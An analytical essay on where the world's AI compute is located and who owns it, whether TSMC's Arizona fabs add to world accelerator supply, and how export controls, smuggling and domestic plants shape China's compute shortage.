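The United States has most of the world's AI compute but makes few of the accelerators that provide it, while Taiwan makes nearly all of them and keeps only a small share. This seems to show that a country does not need its own plants to have computing power. China is the best evidence to the contrary, because it has been short of accelerators since it lost access to foreign suppliers.

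Many countries can be involved in making and using a single accelerator. Its logic dies might come from Arizona, its packaging from Taiwan and its server from Mexico. An American cloud company might then install it in Ireland and rent it to a developer in France. The Irish government could cut off the electricity, and the US government could order the cloud company to stop serving a customer, while the French developer has only a contractual right to use the accelerator.

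### Where the compute is and who owns it

The best estimates by country come from a database of accelerator imports that Epoch AI launched in October 2026. The group combines customs records with estimates of China's domestic production. Nearly all advanced accelerators are packaged in Taiwan, so those used elsewhere must cross a border. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China makes itself.

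The American share is still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that it reached 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's accelerators by number. If that figure and China's share of compute cover the same period, the average accelerator in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

The United States and China together account for 82 percent of the compute added since 2022. Taiwan's own share is harder to find, but it must be less than the remaining 18 percent, which also includes Europe, the Gulf states, Japan and the rest of Asia. Taiwan's share of compute must therefore be far smaller than its roughly 90 percent share of advanced logic production.

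Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of their machines are abroad, and other owners have machines in the United States, so the ownership and location figures are similar partly by coincidence.

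| What is measured | Largest share | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | Taiwan, about 90% | 2024–25 | Analysts' estimates of factory output |
| New AI compute, by destination | United States, 78% | First half of 2026 | Customs records |
| AI compute, by owner | Five US companies, 71% | End of 2025 | Chip sales, company accounts, analysts' estimates |
| Capacity of all data centres, in gigawatts | United States, about 50% | End of 2026 | Building-by-building tracking |

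The data-centre figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which counts 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and about 2 in Latin America. The United States has half of the total and China has 22 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* also puts the American share at roughly half. Both counts include data centres that do ordinary work such as web hosting, so they understate the American lead in AI.

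There is much less information about users. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a new attempt to measure use, but the data cover five developers and can't be used to determine how much compute is available to a hospital in Kenya or a university in Taiwan.

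All of these estimates have gaps. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that far fewer imports are recorded under the US customs code for graphics processors than TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply, probably because most of the processors arrive inside servers. Epoch AI's ownership data group all owners except the largest companies and a few others under "Other", a category Epoch AI can't fully break down. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial tests.

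China's computing power is especially hard to measure. Everlyn and colleagues say that published estimates of its data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and the Federal Reserve treats its own figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds. Counting only the largest sites doesn't help much, because it misses most of the world's deployed AI compute. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, only three of them Chinese, account for about 27 percent of it.

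Even so, only enormous errors would change the basic comparison. If Epoch AI had missed half of China's compute, adding the missing half to the world total would raise China's share from 10 percent to about 18 percent, and the American share would still be about 65 percent.

### What decides who gets accelerators

In an ordinary sale, the country where a chip was made has no special claim to it. TSMC makes the chips a designer orders, and the designer delivers them to customers who have committed to buy and can legally receive them.

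Large cloud companies do well in this system because they can commit early. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a company with a global cloud platform and a profitable existing business can reserve scarce processors and spread the cost over many services. A start-up or a small government has to predict its needs just as far ahead, with less money and fewer other uses for the processors if it guesses wrong.

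Revenue matters for the same reason. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies such as Alibaba can pay for accelerators with income from their other businesses, but China would probably have bought fewer of them than the United States even without export controls.

A buyer also needs a grid connection with enough power to run the accelerators. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and Irish regulators now require new ones to provide generation or storage to match the power they request. In west London, where data centres helped use up the grid's capacity, some housing developers heard in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Companies facing waits like these will install their accelerators elsewhere.

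China, by contrast, has plenty of cheap power but not enough good chips to make full use of it. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe an electricity boom that could help China narrow the gap in AI. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, with up to 286 megawatts for computing equipment. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

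Finally, governments decide who may buy accelerators. A company that wants a US licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sale won't reduce the chip capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components*. The rule gives American buyers priority for a chip whose dies TSMC has made in Taiwan. The US government can impose it because American companies design the accelerators and American technology goes into making them, so this control doesn't depend on having a fab in Phoenix.

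These factors explain fairly well who has computing power, without considering where the plants are. Location could matter in a crisis, though, when a government might seize whatever the plants on its territory produced.

### Whether Arizona has added to world supply

Outsiders can't trace dies from Phoenix to particular buyers. Some may have reached a customer who would otherwise have gone without, but the indirect evidence suggests that they have mostly replaced dies from Taiwan.

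For most of the time since the Arizona fab reached volume production, packaging or memory has been at least as scarce as logic, and dies from Phoenix depend on the same CoWoS packaging capacity as other dies. If the packaging lines were already full, a Blackwell with an Arizona die used capacity that would otherwise have gone to one with a Taiwanese die.

TSMC's Arizona fab can't make dies for Nvidia's Rubin, but it may have slightly increased their supply. TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work, and 3-nanometre wafers, which Rubin uses, were in short supply in 2026. TSMC can spare that equipment more easily if the Arizona fab is making some of the older dies for Apple and Nvidia. Any additional Rubins would have gone to whoever was next in Nvidia's queue.

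The longer-term effect depends on what TSMC would have built otherwise. If a new plant has capacity F, and TSMC would have built a share d of that capacity somewhere else, the plant adds

F × (1 − d)

to world supply. Suppose an Arizona fab can process 20,000 wafers a month and TSMC would have built 70 percent of that capacity in Taiwan anyway. The net gain is 6,000 wafers a month. If TSMC would instead have built the whole fab in Taiwan and opened it a year sooner, the move costs the world 240,000 wafers. That is enough for about 5 million Blackwells, provided that packaging and memory were available.

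The true value of d is probably well above zero, since TSMC has a limited number of engineers who can start up a fab. But it is probably below one, because Taiwan is running short of land and graduates. TSMC's American plants therefore probably add to world supply in the long run, but may reduce it slightly while TSMC is building them.

The compute of accelerators sold worldwide each quarter has nonetheless grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Much of the increase comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google accelerators shipped through Broadcom rose about 65 percent, while their total compute rose 100 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A fab that can only make older designs therefore adds less compute per wafer than one that can make newer designs.

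Even a real increase in supply would hardly change who has the compute. Say that American plants raised the world's supply of new accelerators by 10 percent and that every one of the extra accelerators went to American buyers. The American share of new compute would rise from 78 percent to

(78 + 10) / 110 = 80 percent

The United States already has so much computing power that more production at home can't increase its share by much. China is a better test of whether moving production changes who has computing power, because a country that starts with very little could gain far more.

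### What China lost

China lost access to foreign production in stages. Huawei has been unable to use TSMC legally since 2020, and Nvidia has been unable to sell China its best accelerators since 2022. The US extended its restrictions to HBM in December 2024. Controls on chipmaking tools, especially the most advanced lithography machines, limit how far Chinese plants can replace this production. Epoch AI expects SMIC, China's leading foundry, to advance no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

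SMIC's best process in volume production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. Huawei can partly make up for this by using more silicon in each accelerator, but larger dies are more likely to have defects, and SMIC's yields are thought to be lower to begin with. Huawei's 2026 model, the Ascend 950, uses less silicon than the previous model, with two dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of two of about 665. This is probably because many of the earlier dies came from TSMC and the new ones have to come mostly from SMIC.

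Epoch AI compares the two companies' output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak arithmetic performance.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Accelerators in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026, but its accelerators provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure would still be 6 percent.

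Estimates of SMIC's accelerator output are scarcer, but it can be estimated from Huawei's. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which require about 2.1 million good dies at two per accelerator. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If half the dies work, Huawei needs about 2,500 wafers a month, and if only 30 percent work, it needs about 4,200. Both figures are well below the 20,000 wafers a month planned for TSMC's first Arizona fab.

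Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use a cheaper, slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. The remaining 510,000, about a third of the total, will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding fast. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that Epoch AI cites, expects it to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's designs are improving too. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two parts:

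compute gap = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026 Nvidia's output of computing power is roughly 200 times Huawei's, because Nvidia uses 73 times as much memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. In 2028 the gap would be roughly 100 times (11 × 9). New memory plants in China would cut Nvidia's lead in memory by 85 percent, which on its own would reduce the overall gap to about 30 times, but Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte would more than triple. Huawei would then be making about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

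Other analysts are more optimistic about China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* predicts that Chinese companies will reach HBM4-class memory in 2028 and reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. These figures conflict less with Epoch AI's than they appear to, since 800,000 accelerators a year at an assumed $20,000 each would bring in $4 billion a quarter. Much of the growth also depended on foreign dies and memory, so it is weak evidence of what China can make alone.

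Much of the disagreement is about how quickly Chinese factories will improve, which nobody can observe yet. The estimates also depend on whether one compares memory bandwidth, which limits many AI systems when they answer users. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's instead of about 1 percent.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also concludes that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia, and uses this to argue for keeping the export controls. Epoch AI's report includes an optimistic scenario in which China's memory plants grow much faster than most analysts expect. Even then, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 percent as much in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

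### Other reasons for China's shortage

China's shortage is imperfect evidence because part of it is Beijing's own choice. IFP, an American think tank, reported that Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weakened Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, in 2025, ostensibly to encourage the use of domestic ones. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100, so that stock has more than two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce this year. Chinese officials could add it to the country's compute at any time.

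Smuggling works in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. Both could be right, since Epoch AI's estimate covers a longer period and measures performance rather than the number of chips.

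Trade records give some support to these estimates. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often differ by small amounts, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain innocently. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and may have owners with ties to China.

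Chinese companies also rent accelerators abroad. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and used Nvidia servers there. Estimates of the compute installed in China do not include this rented compute. The US government acted against smuggling and foreign rentals in November 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

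Software is another complication, because it probably makes Huawei's share of usable compute lower than its share of peak performance. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's accelerators, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported that in 2025 DeepSeek was also still answering most of its users' requests on Western hardware.

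Beijing's import bans make the export controls look more effective than they are, while smuggling, rentals and stockpiles hide some of their effect. It is hard to say which distortion is larger. A crude check is to compare China's share of the world's data-centre capacity, about 22 percent, with its share of AI compute, only 10 percent. If accelerators were spread in proportion to data-centre capacity, China would have about twice its present share. Some of that gap would exist even without the controls, because American companies spend much more on AI.

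The controls have clearly mattered, but their effect depended little on where TSMC's fabs were. The United States used its authority over technology to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, even though neither company was American and the fabs were in Taiwan. Moving those fabs to Arizona would not have left Huawei any worse off.

The location of China's own fabs matters much more. Without SMIC and CXMT, Huawei would have had to get every die and memory stack from stockpiles or smugglers. Domestic plants have given China several hundred thousand H100-equivalents in 2026 that no foreign government could easily take away. Their output has also gone to Chinese buyers first. Huawei shelved its plans to sell accelerators abroad because demand at home exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

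Domestic production is therefore valuable to a country that expects others to refuse to sell to it, but much less so to one that can already buy what it wants, at least while trade continues. China's experience suggests that a country needs memory and chipmaking tools as well as fabs, which is far more than the United States, Japan or Germany is trying to build at home.

### What host countries get

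Governments that attract a packaging plant or a fab often hope it will give them a place in the AI economy. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between activities on a country's territory and those of companies based there. They count nine positions in the AI supply chain held by Swiss companies, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities, including packaging and testing, take place in Vietnam. They warn that neither hosting an activity nor being home to a company that performs it gives a government control by itself.

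Mexico supplied 34.5 percent of American server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan's 36 percent, and passed Taiwan in the second quarter, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Yet all of Latin America has less than 2 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. Assembling servers for export, largely from Taiwanese parts, has brought Mexico jobs but not much computing power.

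Malaysia packages chips for American companies and is becoming a data-centre hub, but its packaging work did not earn it much American trust over access to accelerators. Its trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States had asked it in 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived, according to Fortune (2025). American officials were worried that the chips would go on to China.

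Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government never enforced, being a close American ally would have been a better predictor of a country's access to advanced chips than having chip plants. The rule would have capped the number of these chips that a middle group of countries could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes this group as running from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. It included Malaysia and Singapore, although both package chips. New Zealand and Norway, which have almost no chip industry, would have been exempt from the cap. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would also have been exempt, so having chip plants may have helped.

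Malaysia has many accelerators, but foreign companies own many of the data centres, and some of their customers are Chinese. A Malaysian university that wants to use those machines has to pay the going rate. The government could require data centres to reserve some capacity for local users even if the country had no packaging plants.

Japan can't test whether moving production changes who has computing power until TSMC's second Kumamoto fab starts making 3-nanometre dies in 2028. Even then, the dies will belong to whichever designer ordered them, and many will need packaging in Taiwan. Rapidus could be different because the Japanese government is paying for much of it and could ask it to put Japanese customers first. But those customers would still need a competitive accelerator design and a supply of HBM.

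Hosting production gives a government some bargaining power. Malaysia could threaten to hold up packaged chips unless it received a share of them. The threat would be risky, since companies such as Intel and ASE could build their next plants in another country. A host would probably do better to negotiate for a reserved supply of accelerators before construction starts, when it is offering subsidies and the company can still choose between sites.

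### The data that would settle it

Nvidia and the other designers could do the most to resolve the question by publishing yearly deliveries, broken down by country of installation, type of owner and fab of origin. Researchers could then see whether dies made in Arizona go to different buyers than dies made in Taiwan. The designers treat this information as a trade secret, but a government that pays for fabs could require them to report it confidentially and then publish totals.

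Researchers will be better able to judge whether production in Arizona adds to world supply after TSMC and Amkor open packaging plants there, because dies made in Arizona will no longer have to share packaging lines in Taiwan with other dies. They would need TSMC's total wafer and packaging output at each site, and the plans it had before it chose Arizona. A rise in Arizona's output would be weak evidence of added supply if TSMC had cancelled or delayed a similar plant in Taiwan.

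To test whether hosting production increases a country's computing power, researchers could compare the growth of compute in countries that gained an advanced fab or packaging plant with its growth in similar countries that didn't. Japan after 2028 is the obvious case to study. A clear answer is unlikely, because only a handful of countries will gain such plants and their governments often subsidise data centres as well.

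China may provide better evidence sooner. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, and Washington is trying to stop smuggling and rentals. If the stockpile runs out and Washington succeeds, China's new compute in 2027 should depend mostly on what its own plants can make and how many Nvidia chips Beijing lets in. Customs data could show the imports, and teardowns of new Huawei accelerators could show who made the dies and the memory.
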